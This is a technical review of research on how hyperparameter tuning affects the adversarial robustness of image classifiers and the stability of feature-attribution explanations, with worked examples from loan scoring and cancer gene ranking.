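Researchers measure resistance by robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack, and a stronger attack could find errors that this one missed, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than the measured figure.

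### Attacks without access to the model

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how a small change to each pixel affects the error. An attacker without the weights has two main options. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains substitute models, called surrogates, on similar data, creates adversarial examples against them, and submits these to the target. In a query attack, the attacker submits altered inputs to the target itself and uses its outputs to choose the next alteration. Someone attacking the bank could train a surrogate on public loan records or file many slightly different applications.

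A transfer attack works only if the surrogate and the target are sensitive to similar changes. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, express this with an approximation for small changes:

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · S

Here ε is the length of the change to the input, g is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and S is the cosine similarity between this gradient and the surrogate's. S is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. At S = 0.25, the attack raises the target's loss by a quarter as much as an attacker with the target's weights could, and at S = 0 it has almost no effect. Tuning can therefore protect a model from transfer attacks by making its gradients unlike those of the surrogates.

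### How training settings change smoothness

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, examined four settings of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm for image networks: the learning rate, weight decay (the penalty on large weights), batch size, and momentum (how much of each step carries over into the next). They theorize that all four affect robustness through the model's smoothness. A model is smooth if the gradient of its loss changes slowly as the input changes.

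The learning rate limits the curvature of the minima where training can settle. In one dimension, near a minimum where the loss has curvature h, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If ηh is greater than 2, the distance grows with every step and training leaves that minimum. A learning rate of 0.1 can settle only where the curvature is below 20, while a rate of 0.001 can settle where it is below 2,000. Real networks follow this rule only roughly. Larger batches and lower weight decay also tend to allow sharper minima.

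This curvature concerns changes to the weights, but an attacker changes the input. Zimmer and Karame cite earlier work connecting the two, and confirmed on CIFAR-10 that networks trained at lower learning rates had higher curvature with respect to the input.

Smoothness should help against query attacks because the attacker then needs a larger change to cause an error. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the model makes a mistake, and σ the curvature with respect to the input. The length of the necessary change is at least

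c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³

With c = 0.5 and ‖g‖ = 2, this minimum is 0.19 when σ is 1 and only 0.06 when σ is 3.

Smoothness should make a model more vulnerable to transfer attacks, because surrogates trained with ordinary settings are usually smooth and smooth models tend to have similar gradients. Zimmer and Karame compared a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 with targets trained at various rates. The median cosine similarity between their gradients was about 0.25 for targets trained at the higher rates and close to 0 at the lowest rate.

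They also derive an upper limit on how often attacks transfer, and conclude that this limit falls as the target becomes less smooth. But in their formula, higher curvature in the target raises the limit if everything else stays the same. Only the drop in gradient similarity can lower the limit, so the measured similarities support their explanation better than the formula does.

It is also unclear whether the target is protected by its low smoothness or by its difference from the surrogates. All ten surrogates in the main experiments used default settings, so a target with a low learning rate was both less smooth and different from them. An attacker who suspected this defence could also train surrogates at low learning rates, which might weaken the protection.

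### What the gains of 64% and 28% measure

Most of the experiments used ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. Zimmer and Karame trained it as a single model, as an ensemble whose members all learned from the full dataset, and as two kinds of distributed ensemble, in which each member learned from its own share of the data. The shares had a similar mix of classes in one kind and different mixes in the other. Each ensemble averaged the outputs of its three, five or seven members. Each experiment varied one setting and left the others at their defaults.

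The transfer attack used the ten surrogates together. The query attack, SquareAttack, tried random square-shaped changes and could query the target up to 500 times per image. Both attacks used ε = 8/255 on 1,000 test images. The table gives results for three models trained on similar shares of the data.

| Setting changed | New value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, queries |
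|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92% | 5–7% | 45–48% |
| Learning rate (default 0.1) | 0.4 | 92% | 2% | 44% |
| | 0.001 | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| | 0.0001 | 75% | 62% | 20% |
| Weight decay (default 0.0005) | 0.01 | 86% | 7% | 32% |
| | 0.000001 | 82% | 64% | 35% |
| Momentum (default 0.9) | 0.99 | 88% | 4% | 32% |
| | 0.8 | 91% | 24% | 44% |
| Batch size (default 128) | 32 | 93% | 1% | 48% |
| | 2,048 | 79% | 66% | 34% |

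Zimmer and Karame report that a lower learning rate improves robust accuracy against transfer attacks by up to 64 percentage points (from 2% to 66%), and that a higher one improves it against query attacks by up to 28 points (from 20% to 48%). Both gains are differences between the best and worst learning rates they tried.

Lowering the learning rate from the default of 0.1 to 0.001 raises robust accuracy against transfer attacks from 7% to 66%, but reduces clean accuracy by 9 points. Against query attacks, the default is already the best rate in this setup, and lowering it to 0.0001 reduces robust accuracy by 28 points.

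The query results also match the theory less closely. A weight decay of 0.01 should make the model smoother than the default does, but robust accuracy against query-based attacks fell to 32%. This may be partly because such a strong penalty also prevents the network from learning the task well.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, lowering the learning rate had effects in the same directions, but the trade-off was far worse. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 raised robust accuracy against transfer attacks from 11% to 20%, but reduced clean accuracy from 69% to 47% and robust accuracy against query-based attacks from 34% to 12%.

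### Searching for settings that resist both attacks

Since the two attacks favour opposite settings, Zimmer and Karame optimised for both clean accuracy and the lower of the two robust accuracies. They tried 100 configurations using NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that returns a Pareto front. From each front they took a configuration with high robust accuracy that lost at most about 5 points of clean accuracy compared with a single ordinary model.

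| Setup | Clean accuracy | Transfer | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tuned model | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Seven tuned models, each on all the data | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Five tuned models on similar shares | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Three tuned models on dissimilar shares | 90% | 51% | 47% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Networks trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, were more robust than every tuned setup against both transfer and query attacks. They led the five-model ensemble by only 7 points against transfer attacks, but led every tuned setup by at least 21 points against query attacks.

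Tuning still improved resistance to transfer attacks considerably. The single model's resistance was 51%, compared with an average of 8% over all the configurations in the earlier experiments. Its resistance to query attacks rose only from 28% to 30%. That gain could easily be luck, because the standard error with 1,000 images is about 1.4 points and the model was selected from 100 configurations.

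Zimmer and Karame present tuning as the option that needs less computation. The chosen configurations needed 41 epochs of training on average, compared with 186 for default settings, while adversarial training can take 40 hours on a graphics processor for each model. But the 41 epochs cover only training a chosen configuration once. A developer who has to repeat the search for a new dataset must also train the other 99 configurations and attack every one of them.

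The chosen settings follow no simple rule such as "use a low learning rate". The single model had a learning rate of 0.13, above the default, with a batch size of 1,024 and very low weight decay. The five-model ensemble had a learning rate of 0.0017, with a batch size of 32 and a weight decay of 0.005, ten times the default. In all four cases, however, the product of learning rate and weight decay was less than a third of its default value. Earlier work that Zimmer and Karame cite links this product to how strongly training smooths the model. A tuner that adjusts one setting at a time could easily miss such combinations.

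### Are searched architectures easier to attack?

Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, compared ten architectures found by search methods such as DARTS with seven designed by people, including ResNet. They trained all 17 with the same settings for 600 epochs. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 96.7% to 97.2% for the searched architectures and 95.1% to 96.8% for the human-designed ones.

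Besides adversarial examples, some attacks corrupted the training labels or planted a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. Others copied the model by querying it, or tried to tell whether a particular image had been in its training data. The searched architectures tended to be more vulnerable than the hand-designed ones to all of these. For instance, when 20% of the CIFAR-100 training labels were random, the searched architectures lost about 4 points more accuracy.

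Pang and colleagues tested adversarial examples by giving the attacker the network's weights and a specific wrong class to aim for. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against architectures found by automated search more than 90% of the time when the target was the likeliest wrong class, and more than 75% of the time when it was the least likely. Success rates were lower for hand-designed architectures. The searched architectures also tended to fail on the same images. With a smaller perturbation limit of ε = 4/255, over 300 of 1,000 images fooled seven of the ten searched networks, while fewer than 10 fooled all seven hand-designed ones. An attack that used only queries also worked better on the searched architectures.

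A concurrent study by Devaguptapu and colleagues, which Pang and colleagues cite, also found that architectures chosen by automated search tend to be more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### Does a preference for fast training explain the difference?

Pang and colleagues suggest that architectures found by automated search are easier to attack because of how the search saves computation. Search methods usually judge architectures long before training is complete, so they favour those that learn quickly. Networks learn quickly if their loss is smooth and if different batches of examples give similar gradients. The same two properties help an attacker, who also relies on gradients or estimates of them.

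Parts of this account have direct support. Before training, the gradients of the searched networks varied over 100 times less between examples than those of the hand-designed ones. Plots of the loss also looked smoother for DARTS and ENAS, another search method, than for ResNet and DenseNet. Most searched cells were wide and shallow and had several skip connections, which other studies associate with fast training.

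Pang and colleagues also changed the DARTS cell and attacked the new versions:

| Version of the cell | Attack success, likeliest wrong class | Attack success, least likely wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 86.7% |
| Deeper | 88.3% | 72.7% |
| Skip connections replaced | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% |

This is good evidence that depth and skip connections affect vulnerability, at least for DARTS, but weaker evidence about why searched architectures have these features. The changes altered the finished cell, whereas testing the explanation would require varying only how long the search trains its candidates. The deeper cells were more vulnerable to corrupted training labels, so they were not more robust in general.

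The search space is another possible cause. The searched architectures came from similar spaces of cells and operations, and most networks in those spaces may be vulnerable regardless of how a search chooses among them. One of the ten architectures provides a partial check because it was drawn at random from the space, with no preference for fast learners. Pang and colleagues describe it as an exception for backdoors and for identifying training images, where the other nine had similar results. That suggests the selection matters, but it is only one architecture, and they mention no such exception for adversarial examples.

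Their explanation also seems to contradict Zimmer and Karame, who found that smoother models resist query attacks better, but the query attacks differ. Pang and colleagues used one that estimates the gradient from many nearby queries, which is easier when the loss is smooth. SquareAttack makes random changes and keeps those that help.

A smooth loss can still be steep. In the bound above, a model with ‖g‖ = 2 and σ = 1 needs a change of at least 0.19, while for a model with zero curvature but a gradient twice as long, a change of 0.125 is enough. Comparing two models by smoothness alone can therefore misidentify which one is more resistant to attack, and the contour plots do not measure how steep the loss is near the attacked images.

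### Whether architecture matters at all

Andreina and colleagues tested whether an ensemble resists transfer attacks better when its members differ in architecture, optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into weight changes) and learning-rate schedule. Zimmer and Karame cite this work as finding that these choices have minimal influence on robustness. If that broader claim were true, the results of Pang and colleagues would be hard to explain.

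Andreina and colleagues trained ensembles of three, five or seven networks on CIFAR-10 and estimated how varying the members' design and training affected robust accuracy. Mixing architectures raised it by 0.8 percentage points, mixing optimisers lowered it by 0.1 and mixing schedules lowered it by 0.9, but none of these effects was statistically significant. Tuning each member's learning rate, momentum and weight decay separately appeared to raise it by 34.5 points. Mixing architectures can add little to an ensemble's robustness even if some architectures are much more robust than others.

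Tuning accounts for only some of the 34.5 points, because the separately tuned members each learned from their own part of the data, while the members of the comparison ensembles all had the full dataset. Zimmer and Karame later found that, with seven untuned networks at a learning rate of 0.1, robust accuracy against transfer attacks was 0% when every member had all the data and 63% when each had a separate share. On FashionMNIST, an easier dataset of clothing pictures on which robust accuracy was already about 94%, Andreina and colleagues found no significant effect of separate tuning.

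Zimmer and Karame also have data that count against their general claim about architecture. They used MobileNetV2 instead of ResNet-18 to repeat one experiment, in which they trained five networks on dissimilar shares of the data.

| Learning rate | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Transfer | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ResNet-18 | 88% | 47% | 48% |
| | MobileNetV2 | 88% | 12% | 34% |
| 0.004 | ResNet-18 | 82% | 68% | 36% |
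| | MobileNetV2 | 79% | 64% | 34% |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the two architectures have the same clean accuracy, but their robust accuracy against transfer attacks differs by 35 points. At 0.004, that difference almost disappears. The effect of architecture on robustness therefore depends on the training settings, and a comparison at one fixed setting can make the choice of architecture look either decisive or irrelevant.

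Pang and colleagues trained all 17 architectures with one set of hyperparameters, so tuning each separately might have narrowed or widened the gap between searched and hand-designed architectures. A better test would draw many architectures from one search space, tune each and train it fully with several seeds, and then compare equally accurate networks that had learned quickly with those that had started slowly. If the fast learners were more vulnerable to every kind of attack, the explanation based on early stopping would be much stronger.

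### Why adversarial training needs its own tuning

Adversarial training chooses the weights that minimise the loss under the worst allowed change to each training example:

minimise over the weights: Σ max L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with the maximum taken over all changes δ up to size ε

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), approximates it by changing the image in several small steps that each increase the loss, while staying within the limit. The network then learns from the altered image and its correct label.

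With ordinary training, developers often train an image network for as long as they can afford, since test performance usually keeps improving or at least does not get worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this habit is harmful in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. The same thing happened on three other datasets:

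| Dataset | Limit ε | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its test error, which slightly underestimates the lowest errors. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.5 points, so chance cannot explain the 8-point gap on CIFAR-10.

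Stopping training at the right time improved robustness as much as years of new methods had. Plain PGD training, when stopped early, matched the published error of 43.4% for TRADES, a well-known improvement on PGD. TRADES had itself relied on an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. They also tried more gradual learning-rate schedules, penalties on the weights and several ways of altering the training images, but none of these alone did better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled data sometimes did, though the results varied widely from epoch to epoch.

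A search over adversarially trained models has to attack the validation images at several points during training and choose the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. Otherwise, it may rank configurations by how badly they have overfitted at the final epoch. Two configurations with the same peak robust accuracy could score very differently at that epoch because one learns faster.

The best settings can also differ from those for ordinary training. Developers often train a network on unaltered images first and switch to adversarial training later, which saves time. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, tested whether the two phases should share their learning rate, momentum and batch size. They tested 19,208 configurations across three combinations of network and dataset, using about 50,000 GPU hours.

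Separate settings reduced the error by up to 43% on attacked images and up to 80% on clean ones. These reductions are relative, so 43% could mean a fall from 50% to 28.5%. They are also the largest among many comparisons, some of which started from poor settings in the first phase. When Mendes and colleagues compared the best configuration with separate settings to the best with shared settings, the average reduction was 5% for attacked images and 9% for clean ones.

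Even these averages are somewhat biased towards separate tuning. Its search space has 2,560 configurations instead of 320 and includes every shared setting, so its best measured result cannot be worse, and it is more likely to include a lucky score. Still, the largest gains came with lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase, which makes sense because the network already classifies clean images well by then and needs only modest changes. All models in this comparison trained for 16 epochs, so the results do not show how the best settings would change in runs long enough to produce the overfitting that Rice and colleagues observed.

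Accuracy on clean inputs trades off against accuracy under attack, so no single configuration is best. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that robustness depends in complicated ways on the settings of adversarial training, and proposed using existing tuning methods to find the balance a user wants.

The main obstacle is computing time, since PGD training took up to seven times as long as ordinary training in the experiments by Mendes and colleagues. They made the search up to 2.1 times as fast by testing many configurations with a faster form of adversarial training, which changes each image in a single step. The results correlated well with those of full PGD training. But robust accuracy sometimes collapses abruptly partway through single-step training. A search that relied on it alone could reject a configuration that works well with PGD, so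 the best candidates still need full training and a full attack before anyone chooses between them.

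## What does tuning do to interpretability?

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may ask why, and the bank has to explain the decision using the model that the search selected. Tuning affects interpretability in three ways. It determines how simple the model is, and so whether a loan officer can read it directly. It can change which features an explanation method ranks highest, even when accuracy hardly changes. And if nobody understands how the search reached its result, the bank can't explain why it chose this model over another.

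### Simplicity as a side effect

People can measure how complicated a model's predictions are even when the model is too large to read. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl proposed three measures for this in 2019:

- The number of features used counts the features that can change the prediction.
- Main effect complexity describes the curves that show how the prediction changes with one feature at a time. It is the average number of straight pieces needed to follow each curve closely, with more weight on features that move the prediction more.
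- Interaction strength is the share of the variation in the predictions that remains after adding up these separate effects.

In symbols, the score that a model f gives to an application x splits into

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p) + r(x)

where f₀ is the average score, each f_j is the effect of one feature alone, and r is whatever the separate effects miss. Interaction strength is the average of r(x)² divided by the variance of f(x).

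Suppose two loan models, E and F, are both right 90% of the time. E adds up straight-line effects of debt and income. F uses six features. Its curve for debt needs four straight pieces and accounts for half the variation that comes from the features' separate effects. Its other five curves are straight lines, so its main effect complexity is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. In F, the effect of debt also depends on the applicant's years in work, and this interaction accounts for 20% of the variation in the score.

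| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Number of features used | 2 | 6 |
| Main effect complexity | 1 | 2.5 |
| Interaction strength | 0 | 0.2 |

A loan officer can explain a refusal based on model E with two numbers: how much the applicant's debt raised the risk score and how much their income lowered it. In model F, the effect of another $1,000 of debt depends on how much the applicant already owes and how long they have worked, so no single number describes it.

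A search scored on accuracy ranks E and F equally, and would select F if it scored 90.1%. The search chooses the depth of boosted trees in the same way. A tree of depth 1 splits on only one feature, so a sum of such trees has an interaction strength of zero, while a tree of depth 4 can combine up to four features. If depth 4 improves the validation score by a tenth of a point, the search selects it, unless the user has made simplicity a second objective.

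Many learning algorithms do favour simplicity while they fit the weights. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* gives the usual form of the training problem as

minimise: training error + η · J(f)

where J is large for complicated models and the hyperparameter η sets how much that matters. But the search then picks the η with the lowest validation error, so it keeps the model simple only as far as simplicity helps accuracy. J may also measure a kind of simplicity that doesn't help a reader. The common penalty on squared weights shrinks the weights but rarely makes any of them exactly zero, so the model still uses every feature.

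Tuning for accuracy alone can select a less readable model for a tiny gain. In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to recognise attacks in 1.2 million records of 5G network traffic. A decision tree classified 99.959% of the test records correctly and a small neural network 99.961%, a difference of three or four records out of about 182,000. A search for the highest accuracy would still select the network. The tree may also be hard to read, because the researchers used default settings, which in their software don't limit a tree's depth, but each of its decisions follows a single path of yes-or-no questions.

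### How a search grid can decide which genes matter

If the selected model is too complicated to understand directly, people rely on attributions. These matter most when the explanation is the main goal. Cancer researchers, for instance, train classifiers on the activity of thousands of genes, then use attributions to rank the genes and choose which to study in the laboratory.

Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, tested how far that ranking depends on one hyperparameter. The data, from the public Cancer Genome Atlas, included 9,186 tumour samples and 727 normal tissue samples. The classifier was logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, using the 1,000 genes that varied most. Bensmail split the data into training and test sets in 100 ways and fitted a model to each training set at 100 penalty strengths, giving 10,000 models in all. The setting C controls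 the penalty and ranged from 0.001 (strongest) to 1,000 (weakest).

For given data and a given C, this kind of model has exactly one best set of weights, so the models within one split differ only because C differs.

Bensmail used two common attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, to explain each model's predictions for 200 test patients who were hard to classify. SHAP divides a model's output among its features. In logistic regression, a gene's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value for that gene and the average value. LIME changes a patient's values at random many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.

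Average accuracy was 98.4%, compared with about 93% for always answering "tumour". Strongly penalised models were 0.21 percentage points more accurate than weakly penalised ones, and the two made the same prediction in about 99% of cases. But the average explanations at the two ends of the penalty range shared only about 34 of their top 50 genes.

The differences were consistent across splits. Under LIME, the gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of 100 splits for strongly penalised models and never for weakly penalised ones. CCK was in the top 50 in 2 splits for strongly penalised models and 87 for weakly penalised ones. The ranking changed gradually, mostly between C = 0.01 and C = 1. The default search in scikit-learn, a widely used software package, covers this range.

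Researchers often deal with unstable rankings by averaging the explanations of many models. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each fitted models on ten data splits at each of ten values of C between 0.01 and 10, averaged the 100 explanations and reported the top 50 genes as a panel. The typical panel shared 41 of its 50 genes with the most similar fitted model.

The closest model depended on the researcher's grid. Bensmail moved a fixed-width grid to seven positions along the range and simulated 50 researchers at each. Across all 350, the rank correlation between the centre of the grid and the C of the closest model was 0.92 (0.89 with SHAP). Eleven genes were characteristic only of the strongest penalties and four only of weak ones. The table also shows how much of this distinctive content survived.

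| Centre of the grid | C of the closest model (median) | Strong-penalty genes in the panel | Weak-penalty genes in the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 0.0046 | 67% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 0.316 | 0.0215 | 27% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.0327 | 19% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.698 | 17% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.27 | 16% | 100% |

The correlation of 0.92 is less surprising than it looks, because if explanations change smoothly with C, an average over a range of C will resemble a model from that range, and shifting the range will change which model it resembles. The change in the panel's contents is more important. Bensmail compared grids centred at 0.01 and 10, whose models differed in average accuracy by 0.06 points. When each simulated researcher set aside the 25 genes common to both ends and picked the ten best remaining candidates for laboratory work, the two lists shared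 2.4 genes on average.

### Why averaging does not solve it

HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 panels from the grid between 0.01 and 10, yet it is a plausible gene to study. Earlier laboratory work found less of its protein in colorectal tumours than in normal tissue, and in Bensmail's data the gene was less active in tumours at 24 of the 30 tissue collection sites with enough samples to compare.

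Averaging drops HMGCS2 from the panel because of how the grid spaces its values. Of ten values spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 10, only the first falls where the eleven strong-penalty genes are characteristic, and seven fall at the weak-penalty end. Ninety of the 100 explanations in the average therefore give those genes less weight. HMGCS2 ranks 44th in the typical explanation at the strong-penalty end but 113th in the average, below the cutoff of 50. Readers of the panel can't tell that the gene is missing because of the grid.

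Averaging can also produce an explanation that doesn't describe any of the models averaged. For 43 of the 50 researchers, the panel combined the characteristic genes of both ends more fully than any of the 100 models used to produce it. Bensmail had measured each model's accuracy, but the panel doesn't describe any of those models.

Another common approach is to keep only genes that recur in the top 50 of many models. Requiring a gene to recur in 70% of the models shrank the panel to 24 genes. At least one fitted model contained all 24, but the panel included none of the eleven strong-penalty genes. A gene that ranks highly at only one in ten grid values can't reach 70%, even if it does so in every model fitted at that value. Adding neural networks and boosted trees to the pool did not help. At the same threshold, the boosted trees alone retained 13 of 16 genes specific to the strong end,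 while the combined pool retained 6.

A second experiment gave a worse result. Bensmail reconstructed a published study by Lewis and Kemp that predicted resistance to radiation from gene activity in 915 tumours, and repeated its workflow, including the tuning, on 20 random divisions of the patients. On average, a pair of the resulting models shared about nine of their top 50 genes. Even the model closest to the averaged panel included only 23 of the panel's 50 genes, and no gene in the panel was in the top 50 of all 20 models.

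When Bensmail explained one model on two separate groups of 40 patients, the two lists shared about 47 of 50 genes. The lists from two different models explained on the same 40 patients shared about ten, so the choice of patients did not cause the disagreement between models. But the 20 models had different training data and possibly different settings, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of tuning.

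The evidence has several other limits. It comes from a preprint by a single author, who discloses UK patent applications on the method of analysis. All the simulated researchers drew on the same 10,000 models, so simulating 350 of them gives no more evidence about other datasets than simulating one would. Bensmail did not test penalties that remove genes from the model entirely, and used all the patients, including those in the test sets, to choose the 1,000 genes and their scaling. The main simulation did not include another common practice, averaging attributions without their signs.

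The simulation also averages over the grid, whereas an ordinary search returns one configuration. The strongly penalised models were more accurate in 96 of 100 splits, so a search with precise enough scores might select a strong penalty quite reliably. Bensmail did not measure how often realistic tuning would do so.

Not all models behave this way. Boosted trees that differed only in their random seed gave nearly the same SHAP explanation each time. But the experiment didn't vary their depth, learning rate or number of trees, so it doesn't show whether tuning those settings would change the explanations.

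### Hyperparameters as causes of explanations

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, compared how hyperparameters affect a network's predictions with how they affect explanations of those predictions. They used an existing collection of 30,000 small image networks trained on four datasets of objects, clothing and digits. Its creators had drawn the hyperparameters independently at random, including the optimiser, activation function and weight initialisation. This makes it more reasonable to treat differences between the networks as effects of the hyperparameters.

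The explanations were saliency maps, which mark the pixels a network's output depends on most. Karimi and colleagues made them with four methods: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image; integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one; and Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer.

For each image, they compared networks with one value of a hyperparameter to networks with other values, averaging over the remaining settings. They measured how far two predictions or two saliency maps, a and b, were apart by

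distance(a, b) = 2 − 2 · exp(−γ · ‖a − b‖²)

where γ sets the scale. The distance is 0 when a and b are identical and approaches 2 when they are very different. If explanations follow predictions closely, settings that change the prediction for an image a lot should also change its saliency map a lot. As a reference point, Karimi and colleagues included an artificial explanation that simply repeats the prediction, for which the two effects correlate perfectly.

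None of the four methods came close to that reference. The correlation for plain gradients and integrated gradients was higher among more accurate networks, but still only moderate.

A hyperparameter can change a saliency map either by changing the prediction or without changing it. To estimate how much of the effect goes through the prediction, Karimi and colleagues shuffled the predictions among the networks, recomputed the maps and measured how far the correlation fell. A large fall means the maps depended on the actual predictions. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence bypassed the prediction. The gap between the four methods and the ideal also widened as the networks became more accurate, which is a concern because people are more likely to use accurate models.

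This pattern may arise partly because accurate networks mostly give the same correct answer. Their predictions therefore differ little, while their saliency maps in this study varied about as much as those of poor networks. The maps might be wrong, or the networks might be reaching the same answer from different parts of the image. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because its ideal explanation contains only the prediction, not how the network produced it.

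All the networks had the same architecture, with three convolutional layers and 4,970 weights. On CIFAR-10, a network in the middle of the range classified only about a third of the images correctly. Larger networks might show a weaker or stronger effect. Karimi and colleagues also did not test SHAP, which Bensmail and many developers of tabular models use.

### When batch size changes the top features

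Subasi and colleagues changed the settings of a small neural network that detected attacks in a second set of network traffic. They doubled the batch size from 256 to 512, replaced the optimiser RMSprop with Adam, and changed the share of the data held out for testing. Each change produced different top features under SHAP. When they made all three changes together, only one of the top features was the same as with Adam alone.

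Meanwhile, ordinary measures such as accuracy changed by at most 0.1%. That is more than it seems, because 99.4% of the records in this dataset are attacks. Only about 600 of roughly 101,000 test records are harmless, so 0.1% of the test set equals about a sixth of the harmless records. Subasi and colleagues therefore also used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, and remains informative when one class is rare. It changed by up to 2%, so the networks were similar but not quite equally good.

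The experiment does not show that batch size or the optimiser caused the new rankings, because in another part of the study, changing only the random seed also changed the top features on this dataset. Separating the effect of batch size from that of the seed would require training several networks with each batch size and checking whether rankings differ more between batch sizes than between seeds.

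On the 5G dataset, by contrast, the same feature ranked first for the neural network with every seed and explanation method shown. This may be because the 5G data contain less duplicate information. In the 5G dataset, 15 of 91 features had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature, compared with 30 of 77 in the less stable dataset. If two features carry the same information, a network can rely on either one, and small changes in training may determine which it uses.

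Subasi and colleagues conclude that feature-importance explanations have no practical value for cybersecurity experts. Their results for 5G traffic don't support such a general claim, and the instability on the other dataset could have come from the models as well as from the explanation methods.

### Can different explanations all be correct?

An attribution is supposed to describe one model. If two models work differently, correct attributions for them should differ too, so a difference in attributions alone doesn't show that the explanation method has failed.

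Take a linear regression that predicts an outcome from three genes, all measured on the same scale. Genes 1 and 2 are near copies of each other, with a correlation of 0.9, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome. Gene 3 is unrelated to the other two and has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome. If λ is the strength of the penalty on squared weights, the best weights are

w₁ = w₂ = 0.6 / (1.9 + λ) and w₃ = 0.4 / (1 + λ)

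Without a penalty, the weights for genes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.40, so gene 3 ranks first. With λ = 10, they are 0.050, 0.050 and 0.036, and gene 3 ranks last. The order switches at λ = 0.8. Each ranking correctly describes its model. They differ because a weak penalty divides the weight for information shared by genes 1 and 2 between them, while a strong penalty makes each gene's weight depend mainly on its own correlation with the outcome.

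Something similar may have happened in Bensmail's data. Of the twelve genes most characteristic of strongly penalised models, ten differed between tumour and normal tissue in the same direction at most collection sites, compared with five of twelve for weakly penalised models. That would make sense if a strong penalty favours genes that are good markers individually. When Bensmail compressed the 1,000 genes into 50 or 100 uncorrelated components, the explanations also became almost identical across penalties. But compression discards information and changes what the explanations refer to, so Bensmail does not treat correlation between genes as the proven cause.

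Two weakly penalised logistic regressions shared about 48 of their top 50 genes under SHAP but only 31 under LIME. SHAP gives the same logistic regression the same attribution every time, so the differences under SHAP must come from the models. LIME uses random sampling, so some of its disagreement comes from the method itself. When two explanations disagree, a first check is to explain the same model twice. If those results differ as much as the results for different models, the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

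Whether differences between correct explanations matter depends on how people use them. A loan applicant wants to know why the bank's current model refused the loan, and a correct attribution for that model answers the question even if another model in the same Rashomon set would have given a different reason. But if the reason was debt and the applicant spends a year paying it off, the bank may have retuned its model by then so that income matters most. A cancer researcher wants to learn about tumours, so if equally accurate models rank different genes first, one model's ranking is weak evidence about which genes matter in the disease. The researcher would learn more from rankings at several penalty strengths, shown with each model's accuracy.

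### Explaining the search

Even if a bank can explain the selected model, an auditor may ask why the bank chose those settings. A log of trials and scores shows which configuration scored best, but not which of its settings improved the score. In 2025, Wever and colleagues proposed HyperSHAP, which divides a gain in performance among hyperparameters using Shapley values, the same idea from game theory that SHAP uses to divide a prediction among features.

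Suppose tuning the learning rate and the number of trees raised the loan model's accuracy from 86% to 91%. To divide the gain, the bank also needs the scores with only one of the two settings changed:

| Learning rate | Number of trees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | 86% |
| Tuned | Default | 88% |
| Default | Tuned | 87% |
| Tuned | Tuned | 91% |

Changing the learning rate first adds 2 points, and changing it after the number of trees adds 4, so its Shapley value is the average, 3 points. Changing the number of trees adds 1 point if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2. The two values add up to the full gain of 5 points. The settings work better together, because changing both gains 2 points more than the sum of the gains from changing each alone.

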